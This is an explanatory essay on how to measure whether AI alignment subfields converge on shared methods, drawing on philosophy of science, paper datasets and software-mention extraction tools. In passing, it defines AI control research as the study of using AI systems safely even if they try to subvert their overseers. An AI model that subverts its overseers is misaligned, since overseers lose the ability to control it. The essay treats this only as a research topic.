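# Measuring whether alignment subfields are converging on shared methods

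## What would shared methods across alignment research look like?

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and how to notice when they do not. Its researchers work in AI companies, universities, non-profit groups and government institutes, and have backgrounds in machine learning, mathematics, philosophy and computer security. They have formed subfields, each with its own questions and literature. If the subfields are converging on the same methods, their results become easier to compare and build on, and outsiders have some reason to think the field is maturing. No published study appears to have measured this convergence across all the subfields.

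Five subfields cover the range from experiment to pure argument. In a typical interpretability paper, researchers look inside a trained neural network and try to identify which parts produce a given behaviour. In a typical safety evaluation paper, they test AI models, for example with requests for help with a crime, and report how often each model does the forbidden thing. Scalable oversight is the supervision of AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check. A typical paper tests a method for this, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge. A typical agent foundations paper defines an idealized agent and proves something about how it reasons or chooses. Conceptual researchers work mainly by definition and argument, typically describing a way an AI system could go wrong and considering how likely that is. The five subfields differ in size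 and have no sharp boundaries.

### A ladder of sharing

Two research groups can share methods to very different degrees. From the weakest degree to the strongest:

1. The same model. Two interpretability teams both study GPT-2 small, a language model whose weights OpenAI published in 2019.
2. The same software. Both teams use TransformerLens, an open-source library for reading and editing a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output.
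3. The same benchmark. Two safety evaluation teams both test their models on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests.
4. The same named method. Two papers both report "activation patching", which means copying an activation from one run of a model into another run and checking whether the output changes.
5. The same full protocol. Both teams patch the same kind of component, construct the second run in the same way and measure the change in output with the same formula, so that one team's number can stand beside the other's.
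6. The same standard for accepting a result. Both teams agree, for instance, that a set of components explains a behaviour only if the model still shows the behaviour when everything else is switched off.

A field can share models, libraries and method names without sharing procedures. Suppose two teams load GPT-2 small into TransformerLens and patch activations. For the second run, one team adds random noise to the input, and the other swaps one name in the sentence for another. One measures the probability of the right answer, and the other measures the gap between the right answer and a wrong one. The teams could attribute the same behaviour to different components, yet anyone counting names in the two papers would record complete agreement. Using the same method name for different procedures can be called "nominal reuse".

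In the *Postscript* to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, the historian of science Kuhn (1969) pointed out that chemists in the first half of the nineteenth century all worked with constant proportions, multiple proportions and combining weights. These tools had come into common use through Dalton's atomic theory, but the chemists who used them disagreed, sometimes vehemently, about whether atoms existed. Kuhn did not regard this disagreement as a defect. He thought that how much a community has to agree on depends on what its members are trying to do.

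The rungs do not form a strict sequence either. Mathematicians in agent foundations may share no software and still agree about what a proof is, which puts them near the top of the ladder without the lower rungs. Two debate experiments can share the name of the protocol but use different models and questions. Each rung therefore needs its own count, because a single score for "sharing" would hide most of what we want to know.

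### Convergence, standardization and concentration

Three further words are easy to run together. Imagine a subfield that publishes 100 papers a year:

- Concentration: this year 60 of the 100 papers use one benchmark, and the other 40 are scattered over thirty more.
- Convergence: three years ago only 20 of the 100 used that benchmark.
- Standardization: the 60 papers all run it with the same default settings and the same scoring rule, so a reader can put their results in one table.

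If the number of teams using the benchmark had stayed at 60 for a decade, the subfield would be concentrated but not converging. If each of those 60 teams had written its own scoring rule, the subfield would have converged on a benchmark without standardizing how to score it.

Comparing subfields requires a fourth notion, overlap, which is the degree to which two subfields use the same items in the same proportions. If interpretability researchers all used one model and scalable oversight researchers all used another, both subfields would be highly concentrated but would not overlap. Subfields converge when their overlap rises over time, although the formulas for measuring overlap can be misleading.

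### Why shared methods suggest a settled field

Philosophers and sociologists of science have long treated common methods as evidence that a group has stopped arguing about foundations and begun to accumulate results. In the classic version of this view, Kuhn asked what the members of a specialty share that explains why they communicate so fully and agree so closely in their judgments. He first called it a "paradigm", but one sympathetic reader found that his book used the word in at least twenty-two different ways, and in 1969 he replaced it with "disciplinary matrix", which has four main components. Symbolic generalizations are formulas such as f = ma that members use without dissent. Models range from convictions about what the world contains to useful analogies, such as treating gas molecules as tiny billiard balls. Values include accuracy, simplicity and consistency. Exemplars, which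 he thought were the least understood part of his work, are concrete solved problems that students and researchers learn from and then imitate.

Exemplars matter because knowing a formula is not enough to apply it. Kuhn called f = ma a law-sketch because it takes one form for free fall, another for a pendulum and a less recognizable one for a gyroscope. By working through problems, students learn to see a new situation as like an old one. Researchers do the same. Galileo learned to see a ball rolling down one incline and up another as like a pendulum. Huygens then treated a solid pendulum as a collection of Galileo's point-pendulums, and Daniel Bernoulli worked out the speed of water leaving a tank by treating the flow as like Huygens's pendulum. On this account, a shared worked example is much better evidence of a common research practice than a shared instrument. In interpretability, the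 nearest counterpart would be a well-known analysis of a small model that newcomers reproduce before they attempt their own.

Exemplars also show where communities divide. All physicists begin by studying the inclined plane and the conical pendulum. Solid-state physicists and field theorists later both use the Schrödinger equation, but they share only its more elementary applications. Alignment subfields could similarly share introductory techniques but little else.

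Kuhn wrote that a sociologist or linguist who finds that everyone in a community accepts f = ma has not learned much about what they mean by it or how they apply it. The same limit applies to counts of method names. It also applies to shared values, the top rung of the ladder, because scientists can hold the same values and apply them differently. Einstein found an insupportable inconsistency in the old quantum theory, while Bohr saw a difficulty that ordinary work could be expected to resolve. Two alignment researchers may likewise agree that an explanation must be "faithful" to the model and then disagree about whether the first real case meets that standard.

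Shared methods do not by themselves make a field mature. Kuhn originally described a field as maturing when it acquires a paradigm, but by 1969 he held that the competing schools of an immature field have paradigms too. In his later view, a mature field has a different kind of paradigm, one that identifies challenging puzzles and supplies clues to their solution. Researchers in one alignment subfield could therefore all use the same protocol and still be a school within an immature field.

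He added that one should first identify the community by its conferences, circulated drafts, correspondence and citations, and only then ask what its members share. Defining the community by what its members share would make the finding circular. If "interpretability" meant "papers that use activation patching", we would find perfect agreement on activation patching.

Kuhn says little about why a method spreads. *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*, a 1988 study by the sociologist Fujimura, examines this question by tracing the rise of oncogene research in America through interviews, laboratory observation and documents. Oncogene research rests on the theory that certain normal genes can turn into cancer genes. Fujimura attributed its success to a "package" that joined this theory to new techniques for cutting, copying and recombining DNA. She used "package" to mean a clearly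 defined set of conventions for action that reduces the need for discretion and for trial and error.

The techniques had to become easy before they could spread. Separating DNA by length in a centrifuge had once taken "golden hands", but standardized electrophoresis equipment made it routine. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory published a manual of recipes in 1982. Companies sold enzymes by mail order, and a non-profit collection sent out DNA probes for little more than the cost of shipping. Researchers could then use the theory to decide what to do with these tools and how to interpret the results. A laboratory that had been studying radiation damage, for example, could start a new line of experiments at modest cost by sending one student to learn the techniques.

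The National Institutes of Health listed 54 oncogene projects worth $5.5 million in 1983, and 648 projects worth $103.2 million in 1987. Some of that growth may be relabelling. The agency had no oncogene category in its database before 1983, and the director of the National Cancer Institute told Fujimura that he talked to Congress about oncogenes because nobody there understood "molecular genetics". Researchers adopt popular names for work they might have done under other names, which could also inflate counts of named methods in alignment papers.

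Fujimura's account gives reason to doubt that shared methods indicate settled knowledge. Researchers joined oncogene research because its problems were doable, fundable and quick to publish, and by 1984, in her judgment, they were joining mainly because others had. That year the journal *Science* still called the evidence that oncogenes cause human cancers "circumstantial", so the community had agreed on methods well before it had strong grounds for agreeing on what was true. Alignment researchers also need publishable results on short timescales, so a quick rise in a technique's use would be weak evidence that it is sound.

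*Repertoires* (Ankeny and Leonelli, 2016) widened the list of things a group has to share. A repertoire includes skills, habits, materials, funding arrangements, institutions and theories, as well as the knowledge of how to make them work together. Ankeny and Leonelli call this fit "alignment", a use of the word unrelated to AI alignment. Their main examples are the communities that study the fruit fly, the nematode worm *C. elegans* and the weed *Arabidopsis*. These communities have central stock centres for specimens, common databases, public funding and a custom of sharing data before publication, and each of these supports the others. Without public funding, for instance, the custom of sharing would be hard to keep up.

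Ankeny and Leonelli's counter-example is mouse research, which is the most useful case for anyone counting tools. Far more researchers work on mice than on any of the other organisms, and they had both the concept of a model organism and the sequencing technology. But they did not develop shared practices and norms, because most mouse research over the preceding three decades had taken place in private facilities, under intellectual property rules that made strains expensive and prevented free common stocks and databases. In the terms above, mouse research was highly concentrated and poorly standardized. Ankeny and Leonelli still credit it with critical contributions to biomedicine, and they insist that a repertoire is neither necessary for producing knowledge nor something every group should aspire to. A low level of sharing in an alignment subfield would therefore not show that the subfield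 is failing.

They also observe that once a tool or norm is thoroughly entrenched, people stop discussing it and newcomers copy it. This complicates measurement, because a field's most standard practices may be the ones its papers mention least.

Dietrich and Crowe, in *Repertoires and the Problem of Piecemeal Change*, objected that a repertoire will rarely persist or change as a whole, because its components vary one at a time. If they are right, alignment subfields are unlikely to adopt a complete package together, and a study that looked only for complete packages would miss most of the change. Sample (2016), in *Silent Performances*, objected that Ankeny and Leonelli consider money and institutions but still explain science too much through factors internal to it. This concern applies to alignment to a lesser degree, since the cause of a shared method may lie outside the field.

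### The common-supply explanation

Most experimental alignment research uses resources from the rest of machine learning, including openly released language models, programming libraries such as PyTorch, general-purpose benchmarks, and rented computing power. When a company releases a good free model, interpretability researchers and scalable oversight researchers may both switch to it within months, and so may people who work on translation or medical records. The overlap between the two alignment subfields would then rise for reasons unrelated to alignment.

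Kuhn described an older case of specialists sharing tools. Until about 1920, he wrote, many groups of specialists used theories of matter as tools, and the theories belonged to no single scientific community. Sharing them did not make those groups one community. Recombinant DNA techniques likewise spread through almost every branch of biology, but a botanist who ordered enzymes from the same catalogue as a cancer laboratory had not joined the oncogene bandwagon.

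A control group of unrelated machine learning research can help test whether common supply explains growing similarity between two alignment subfields. If the subfields grow no more similar to each other than to the control group over the same years, common supply is enough to explain the change. The origin of a shared item also matters. Shared use of PyTorch is almost no evidence of convergence, but shared use of a tool that alignment researchers built for an alignment problem is stronger evidence, because the tool's design reflects a view of the problem. Fujimura made this point about the DNA probes that oncogene researchers gave away, each of which had a hypothesis about the causes of cancer built into its design. Agent foundations and conceptual work offer a further comparison because they use little of what machine learning supplies. If common supply explains the change, overlap should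 rise among the three experimental subfields and change little in these two. Real convergence confined to the experimental subfields would produce the same pattern, however, so the control group is still needed to distinguish the two explanations.

The sixth rung of the ladder seems to escape the problem, because a supplier can deliver a model but not agreement about what a result means. The fifth is less secure because evaluation harnesses, the programs that run models on benchmarks and score the results, come with default settings. Teams that never change the defaults will end up with identical protocols that none of them chose. Ankeny and Leonelli describe a similar effect in molecular biology, where mass-produced instruments yield a narrow range of data types, giving researchers an incentive to keep exploring those data even when a new question might call for different ones.

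## Which papers count as alignment research, and how are they divided into subfields?

A rate of reuse is the number of papers that use a tool, benchmark or method, divided by the number of papers in the collection. Suppose that 200 papers use TransformerLens. In one recent dataset, they would make up 30 percent of the interpretability papers, 9 percent of the safety papers and less than half of one percent of all the machine learning papers. Because the rate depends on the collection, anyone who reports one has to explain which papers they collected and why.

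### Papers at the main machine learning conferences

The dataset in that example is the AI Safety Research Tracker, released in July 2026 and described in *How much of ML research is about AI safety*. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted by three leading machine learning conferences: ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026, and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. A large language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classified each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2 percent, in the safety class. Each of those papers was then assigned to one of 17 subdomains and scored on a seven-point rubric for how centrally it addresses safety.

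| Subdomain | Papers | Subdomain | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | Scheming and deception | 34 |
| Alignment training | 457 | Agent foundations | 27 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | Policy and governance | 26 |
| Red-teaming | 286 | Control | 9 |
| Safeguards | 199 | Strategy and forecasting | 8 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | Model organisms | 5 |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 55 | Biorisk | 3 |
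| Monitoring | 53 | AI welfare | 2 |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | | |

Interpretability makes up 28 percent of the safety papers, alignment training (methods for training a model to behave as intended) 20 percent, scalable oversight 7 percent and agent foundations about 1 percent.

These subdomains do not exactly match the five subfields. Safety evaluation has no row. A narrow definition of it would cover red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures) and dangerous capability evaluations, which together contain 341 papers. A broad definition would add scheming and adversarial robustness, for a total of 673. If 50 papers used the same benchmark, the reuse rate would be 15 percent under the narrow definition and 7 percent under the broad one. Conceptual work has no row either, and the closest subdomain, strategy and forecasting, has eight papers.

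The collection also changes quickly from year to year. The conferences accepted 9 safety papers in 2019, 101 in 2023 and 999 in 2026, even though NeurIPS 2026 has not yet taken place. Safety's share of all accepted papers rose from 0.3 to 8.3 percent. About three quarters of the 2,328 papers date from 2025 or 2026, so a rate of reuse for the whole period would mostly describe those two years. Adversarial robustness was the largest area from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023.

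The tracker's makers searched the full texts of papers for ties to a list of safety organizations, fellowship programmes and funders. They found ties in 5 of the 9 papers from 2019 and in 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 that they could retrieve. They concluded that most of the growth comes from researchers outside the dedicated safety organizations. This could distort a measure of convergence. If the newcomers bring their own tools from the rest of machine learning, the share of papers that use an established alignment tool could fall even as its number of users rises and no earlier user gives it up.

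The tracker counts only accepted papers, so it leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, which its makers consider a large part of safety research. They therefore describe their analysis as a view of how safety enters mainstream AI research, not as a study of the whole safety field. Their organization search gives a lower bound, and they estimate that it missed about 10 percent of affiliations. They did not score papers for relevance to existential risk because they found language models poor at judging it. They call the boundary between safety and the neighbouring classes "inherently fuzzy", and they published the rubric and the model's reasoning for every paper so that others can check them.

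That boundary matters most for interpretability. The tracker puts explainable AI, an older and broader body of work on making model decisions understandable, in a different class. Counting those papers as interpretability would probably change the set of popular tools.

### What forum posts add

An earlier study, *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022), included much of what the tracker leaves out. It collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a curated website where alignment researchers publish, and 707 alignment papers from the preprint server arXiv. It also collected blogs, reports, newsletter summaries, transcripts and wiki entries, but analysed mainly the forum posts and preprints.

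They used SPECTER to turn each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Where a forum post had no abstract, they used its first few paragraphs. They then grouped the articles with k-means, which sorts items into a number of groups the user chooses, and settled on five. They labelled the groups agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment, AI governance and value alignment, based on the wording and the most prolific authors in each. Alignment foundations, which covers formal and conceptual work on the field's basic ideas, was the largest, with 988 of 3,201 articles.

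Work on foundations, values and governance tended to appear on the forum, and work on agents and tools on arXiv. Articles were most unevenly distributed among researchers in foundations, where the five most prolific writers account for up to 444 of the 988 articles. A high rate of method reuse there might reflect the habits of a few people, so it would be sensible to count authors as well as articles.

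The study is now mainly of historical interest because it covers the field only up to early 2022, before most of today's experimental papers existed. It still shows how the choice of papers can create a false trend. In the first version of the data, alignment papers on arXiv fell sharply after 2019. The researchers suspected that this was because they had started from bibliographies compiled in 2020 or earlier. They trained a classifier to recognize alignment papers, ran it over arXiv's artificial intelligence section and found that such papers were increasing as fast as forum posts. A count of tools based on the first version would have made anything introduced after 2020 look almost unused.

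The missing papers also affected how far apart the subfields seemed. *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, a forum summary of the study, says that alignment foundations "remains largely disconnected" from the applied clusters, but that papers the researchers added later seemed to fill some of the gap between foundations and agent alignment. Some of the separation was therefore probably due to incomplete data. The researchers also acknowledge that differences in format between forum posts and arXiv papers bias the embedding, which may account for more of the separation.

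Even a perfect map of this kind would not show whether subfields share methods. Kirchner and colleagues warn that articles in the same cluster are similar in meaning but do not necessarily have similar methods or research agendas. A study of method reuse could use the number of papers in each cluster as its denominators, but someone would still have to read the papers to identify their methods.

### Keywords, citations and expert lists

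There are three main ways to decide which papers count as alignment research. A researcher can select papers by their text, either by searching for certain words or by having a language model apply a written definition. A researcher can also group papers by whom they cite, or ask people who know the field to make a list.

Keyword search is the oldest and simplest way to identify alignment papers. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, adjusted their database queries until about 90 percent of a sample of results were relevant. This percentage measures how much irrelevant material a search lets in, but not how much relevant material it misses. They left out some topics, such as verifiability, because too many of the results were still irrelevant.

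Juric and colleagues also made an early attempt to rank the field's "tools and techniques" by counting the keywords attached to articles. Machine learning came first with a count of 3,052, followed by classification and deep learning. Decision trees had 1,017 and fuzzy systems 929. The journal with the most technical safety articles was *Expert Systems with Applications*. The collection was so broad that the ranking mostly describes applied machine learning, and few people in today's alignment subfields would recognize it as a list of their methods.

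Labelling papers by definition works better when they use unexpected words, but the result depends on the definition. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses a deliberately broad definition that includes robustness, explainability and bias. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* uses it to count about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023, many times the tracker's total. According to ETO's *How we define AI safety tools*, the definition ordinarily excludes research agendas and theoretical inquiry into what fairness or ethics should mean. A paper whose main contribution is "reframing a problem" is also less likely to count. Much conceptual alignment work reframes problems, so even a broad definition can leave it out.

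Grouping papers by citation can turn up relevant work that keyword searches would miss. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used CSET's Map of Science, which groups publications by citation links. They looked for research on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns its objective from people instead of being given it directly. They found 42 clusters in which at least 5 percent of papers contained one of their keywords and at least half were AI papers. They cut these to 13 by reading titles. They then read samples of titles and abstracts and dropped every cluster in which less than 40 percent of papers seemed relevant, which left eight clusters with 15,197 papers.

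Toner and Acharya excluded a cluster of 1,268 papers on AI risk, superintelligence and related questions, many of them philosophical, because fewer than half of its papers were AI papers, the minimum they required. They described it in an appendix instead. They also excluded a cluster on natural language processing that included work on how neural networks represent language. They judged only 16 percent of that cluster relevant and called the estimate especially tentative. Much current interpretability research studies language models, so the 2022 boundary may have excluded some of that research's closest predecessors.

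Sorting papers by hand is also uncertain. For one reward learning cluster, the brief gives the relevant share as 81 percent in the main text and 56 percent in an appendix.

Citation clusters have two further drawbacks for measuring convergence. First, they change as new papers cite old ones. By the time Toner and Acharya published, an update to the map had replaced all their clusters with roughly similar ones. A study of change over time would have to freeze each cluster's membership or work out which new cluster continues which old one. Second, they introduce the circularity that Kuhn warned against. Researchers often cite the tools they use, so two papers that both cite TransformerLens are more likely to be placed in the same cluster. High reuse of TransformerLens within that cluster would then be partly a result of how the cluster was built.

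Expert lists can include work in any format. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a project of Arb Research, groups about 800 links to papers and posts by research agenda. It covers the year up to 30 November 2025. It draws on arXiv, the Alignment Forum and social media, and keeps about 700 of the more than 2,000 links in its raw collection.

They spent only about two hours on each entry and admit that they mostly captured "legible work on legible problems". One reader whose own research was listed reported that three entries had correct links but titles that matched no real papers. An expert list is also hard to repeat, because another group might choose differently and give the agendas other names. I still expect it to be the best of the three options for finding conceptual work, if someone checks the entries.

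### Papers that belong to two subfields

The Shallow Review lists some papers under more than one subfield. For example, a paper by Minder and colleagues on crosscoders, a tool for comparing the internals of two models, appears under both model diffing and sparse coding. The tracker assigns every paper exactly one subdomain, which avoids double counting but hides which papers belong to two subfields. Those papers are some of the best evidence that methods are crossing between subfields.

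The counting rule can change the result a good deal. Imagine 100 papers that belong only to interpretability, 40 that belong only to scalable oversight and 20 that belong to both. Suppose that half of the interpretability-only papers, all 20 of the shared papers and none of the oversight-only papers use a certain tool. The tool's rate of use in scalable oversight is then:

- 33 percent if each shared paper counts fully in both subfields (20 of 60);
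- 20 percent if each shared paper counts as half a paper in each (10 of 50);
- zero if all the shared papers go to interpretability (0 of 40).

Full counting shows how many oversight papers use a tool, but it also automatically raises the overlap between the subfields because the same 20 papers are counted in both. Half counting reduces this effect without removing it. The safest approach is to report the shared papers separately and calculate the overlap with and without them. If the overlap rises over time only when they are included, a growing group of researchers is working in both subfields while the rest continue as before. Co-authorship networks can help identify that group.

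### How agent foundations nearly disappears

The choice of collection matters most for the two subfields that run few experiments.

| Collection | Period | Forum posts included? | Work on foundations or related theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | 2019–2026 | No | 27 of 2,328 papers (1%) |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Up to early 2022 | Yes | 988 of 3,201 articles (31%) |
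| *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* | Year to November 2025 | Yes | 65 entries in a list of about 800 links (8%) |

The three percentages are not strictly comparable. Kirchner and colleagues' foundations cluster includes conceptual work that the tracker would put elsewhere or leave out. The 65 entries in the Shallow Review cover several kinds of theory. Only ten of those entries are under the heading "agent foundations", and some of the 65 may be duplicates. Experimental work has also grown greatly since 2022, which would have reduced foundations' share of any collection. A forum post can be much shorter than a conference paper, so counting each as one item gives a lot of weight to people who post often.

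Even so, coverage must explain much of the difference. The tracker contains only 114 safety papers of all kinds from 2019 to 2022, whereas Kirchner and colleagues had found 2,138 Alignment Forum posts by early 2022. The Shallow Review lists ten agent foundations entries from a single year, while the tracker lists 27 papers over eight years.

Counts of conference papers also leave out work in experimental subfields. The tracker has nine papers on control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to subvert their overseers, while the Shallow Review lists 22 control outputs in one year. Conference counts also omit the interpretability and evaluation research that AI companies publish as reports on their own websites.

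Agent foundations has 27 papers over eight years, or between three and four a year. One paper adopting a new tool would move the annual reuse rate by about 30 percentage points, so no trend could be distinguished from chance. Researchers therefore could not compare experimental with non-experimental subfields, which is one of the few available checks on the common-supply explanation. A study based only on conference papers could find rising reuse across "alignment research" when it had measured only interpretability, training and red-teaming. To make the comparison, researchers would need to include forum posts and reports, and to give separate rates for each publication type so that a change in the mix does not look like a change in methods.

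## How can software, datasets and methods be extracted from papers automatically?

After assigning papers to subfields, researchers need to find out which software, datasets and methods each paper used. Reading the papers is accurate but slow. *Don't mention it* (Druskat, Chue Hong and colleagues, 2024) reports that 36 paid student assistants took two years to hand-label SoftCite, a collection of software mentions in biomedical and economics papers. Larger studies therefore rely on programs that work in six steps. They obtain the full text, parse it, detect names, merge different spellings of the same name, link each name to a particular artefact, and classify the reason for each mention.

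Errors accumulate across the steps. If each of the six steps handled 95 percent of mentions correctly and the errors were independent, only 74 percent of mentions would be correct at the end. Developers have tested these programs mostly on biomedical and social science papers, and there appears to be no published test on alignment papers.

A made-up sentence in the style of an interpretability paper shows what can go wrong: "We patched activations in GPT-2 small using TransformerLens." A superscript 14 after the last word points to the bibliography. A perfect program would record the library (TransformerLens), the model (GPT-2 small) and the method (activation patching).

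### Obtaining and parsing the text

A sentence like this rarely appears in an abstract, so the program needs the whole paper. In *How to build an Open Science Monitor based on publications?* (2024), Bracco, Jeangirard and colleagues describe the French government's system for tracking how openly its researchers publish. They download as many full texts as they can, which European law permits for research if they have lawful access to the papers. Analysing 700,000 PDFs cost them about €20,000, or less than three cents each, not counting staff and permanent servers. At that rate, analysing the 2,328 safety papers in the AI Safety Research Tracker would cost less than €70, so computing costs are no obstacle to a study of alignment.

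Most pipelines use GROBID, a program that turns a PDF into structured text with separate headings, paragraphs and references. If GROBID attaches a superscript reference number to a library's name, the result can be "TransformerLens14", where the 14 looks like a version number. In *A large dataset of software mentions in the biomedical literature* (2022), Istrate, Li and colleagues report that their curators struggled to tell versions from reference numbers in strings such as "Autodock Vina19".

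It is unclear how often this happens. In *The INRIA DataLake*, Foppiano, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested GROBID and a software extractor on about 1.6 million documents from HAL, the French national research repository. They measured speed and reliability but left the effect of parsing errors for later work. Forum posts are already structured web pages, so they may parse more cleanly than conference PDFs. That alone could give conceptual work a different error rate from interpretability work.

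### Detecting names

Istrate and colleagues fine-tuned SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific text, on SoftCite to recognize software names. They ran it on millions of papers to create the CZ (Chan Zuckerberg Initiative) Software Mentions dataset, which contains 19.3 million mentions from PubMed Central, an open collection of biomedical papers, and more from publishers. *The software space of science* (2026), for example, uses the dataset to map disciplines by their software.

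On SoftCite itself, the detector had a precision of 0.91, meaning 91 percent of the names it marked were correct. Its recall was 0.94, meaning it found 94 percent of the names that were there. Its F1, the usual summary of these two numbers, was 0.92. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum.

In the invented sentence, such a detector would probably find "TransformerLens". It might also mark "GPT-2 small", depending on whether its training data labeled models as software. It would not be trained to mark "patched activations".

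The SOMD shared tasks, in which teams run competing systems on the same data, give a better idea of how well detectors work on text unlike their training data. *NFDI4DS Shared Tasks for Scholarly Document Processing* (Abu Ahmad, Abdulla et al., 2025) reports that the best of six teams in 2025 reached an F1 of 0.89 on text like the training data and 0.63 on text from a different distribution. The 0.89 is an average of the scores for finding names and attributes and for working out how they relate, such as which version number belongs to which program. Alignment papers would differ from the training data of any detector trained on biomedicine, so 0.63 is the more realistic expectation.

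Other collections are closer to alignment in subject. Tan and Duan (2026), in *Multi-Disciplinary Dataset Discovery from Citation-Verified Literature Contexts*, describe a progression from SciERC, which covers computer science papers, to SciREX, which extended extraction to whole documents, and DMDD, a large collection of dataset mentions from many fields. Extraction needs to cover whole documents because authors often name a method in one section and apply it in another. *SciER* (2024) labels datasets, methods and tasks. GSAP-NER, which Abu Ahmad and colleagues plan to use in a future shared task, labels mentions of machine learning models and datasets. A detector trained on GSAP-NER would have the best chance of recognizing GPT-2 small as a model.

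### Merging different spellings

The same software can appear under many names because authors write its name differently and extraction introduces errors. Istrate and colleagues extracted more than 500 different strings for BLAST, a tool for comparing genetic sequences. TransformerLens may appear as "Transformer Lens", "TL" or its original name, "EasyTransformer".

The simplest way to merge names is to compare their letters. Alkan, Grezes and colleagues (2026), in *Do Lexical and Contextual Coreference Resolution Systems Degrade Differently under Mention Noise?*, did this with a score equal to twice the number of matching characters divided by the total number of characters in both names. In one of their tests, they merged any two names that scored at least 0.83. The same rule gives mixed results for interpretability software:

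| Compared with "TransformerLens" | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Transformer Lens" | 30/31 = 0.97 | Correctly merged |
| "EasyTransformer" (its old name) | 22/30 = 0.73 | Wrongly kept apart |
| "Transformers" (a general library from the company Hugging Face) | 24/27 = 0.89 | Wrongly merged |

The last error would especially harm a study of convergence, because the study would count a general-purpose library as a specialized interpretability tool.

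A stricter rule avoids this error but misses more true matches. Istrate and colleagues used a different formula with a threshold of 0.97, and "Transformers" and "TransformerLens" score 0.96 on it. In 5,884 pairs of names that curators labelled, 95 percent of the pairs the pipeline merged were true matches, but it found only 56 percent of all true matches. In a count of tools, each missed match can make one popular tool look like two less popular ones.

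Istrate and colleagues tried to solve the problem by comparing the words around each name, but found that different packages looked alike because authors mention them in similar sentences. This method would probably also confuse TransformerLens with nnsight, since both are libraries for examining a model's internals.

Scores for merging look much better in SOMD 2026, but its data are easy. *Semantic Centroids and Hierarchical Density-Based Clustering for Cross-Document Software Coreference Resolution* (Matela and Krüger, 2026) reports scores of 0.98 on hand-labelled mentions and 0.96 on about 220,000 automatically detected ones, each an average of three F1 measures for grouping. Alkan and colleagues counted an average of only 1.14 spellings per program in the training set, and Matela and Krüger observed that no spelling referred to two different programs.

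The scores also depend on the names that the detector supplies. Alkan and colleagues deliberately corrupted the input to their two systems. Shifting the boundaries of the names lowered F1 by 0.20 for letter matching and by 0.07 for a system that also used context. Substituting other mentions lowered it by 0.52 and 0.63, respectively.

### Why linking is less reliable than detection

The next step is to link the name "TransformerLens" to the right repository. The CZ pipeline searched for exact names in four curated or specialized catalogues and on GitHub, where anyone can publish code under any name. A GitHub search for an interpretability library could therefore return the original, modified copies and coursework.

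Istrate and colleagues' curators checked 50 links and found 27 correct, 3 wrong and 20 unclear. Nineteen of the unclear links led to GitHub, where some repositories were empty or nearly so. Of the 15 links to the other catalogues, 14 were correct.

Druskat and colleagues got worse results when they checked the same dataset. Of 78 mentions that could have had a link, 16 had none and 7 had links to several different programs. Of the 55 with a single target, 36 (65 percent) led to the wrong software, so 19 of the 78 mentions had a single correct link. Their abstract gives 20.5 percent as the share of mentions that had a link, but according to the paper's counts, this is the share that had none.

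The two checks found 6 and 65 percent of links wrong, but they disagree less than those figures suggest. If all the links that Istrate's curators called unclear were wrong, the error rate in that check would rise from 6 to 46 percent. Druskat and colleagues also took only one mention of each name, so obscure programs counted as much as famous ones. Both samples are too small to establish the true rate, but neither supports using automatic GitHub links without checking them.

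Linking went even worse in *The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software* (Mockus, 2026), where the system linked none of the 65 relevant cases in a hand-labelled benchmark. Mockus concludes that detection is solved and linking is not. His claim about linking is well supported, but he overstates how well detection works. Of the 10,000 strings that Istrate and colleagues' detector extracted most often from the main PubMed Central collection, their curators judged only 70 percent to be software and 22 percent not to be, and they could not decide about the rest.

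Druskat and colleagues found similar errors in individual mentions. In a dataset of COVID-19 papers, 69 of 150 mentions (46 percent) did not refer to software. The abstract says 54 percent, but that is the share that did. In the CZ dataset, 23 of 100 mentions did not refer to software, even though the team sampled only names that Istrate's curators had approved. Approved names can still produce errors because the same word can name a program in one paper and something else in another.

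Alignment researchers could avoid much of this trouble because they have relatively few specialized tools. They could list perhaps a hundred, with the aliases, former names and official repository of each, and search papers for those. The search would miss tools that were not on the list, so people from every subfield would need to help write it. A list written only by interpretability researchers would make scalable oversight and agent foundations look as though they shared very little.

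### Did the authors use it?

A paper can mention TransformerLens without using it. In the invented sentence, the word "using" shows that the paper used the library. "Unlike TransformerLens, our library supports larger models" would be a comparison, and "Tools such as TransformerLens have made experiments easier" would be background. A mention in the paper that introduced the library would count as creation.

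The French monitor sorts mentions into use, creation and sharing, although Bracco and colleagues do not report how accurate this step is. Tan and Duan record whether authors used a dataset as a resource, modified it or evaluated something against it. A study of alignment would at least need to separate mentions of use from background mentions. As a tool becomes famous, more papers mention it in their introductions, so a count of all mentions would rise even if the number of users stayed the same.

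### What large language models add

Large language models can label training data for a new subject without students spending years on it. In *Extracting Dataset Mentions in Forced Displacement and FCV Documents*, Macalaba, Solatorio and colleagues (2026) looked for mentions of datasets in papers and reports about refugees and conflict. They first ran a small existing detector with a low threshold, so it returned many doubtful candidates. OpenAI's GPT-4o then rejected the bad candidates and corrected the boundaries of the good ones. They added artificial examples and trained the small detector on the result, so it could process new documents without GPT-4o.

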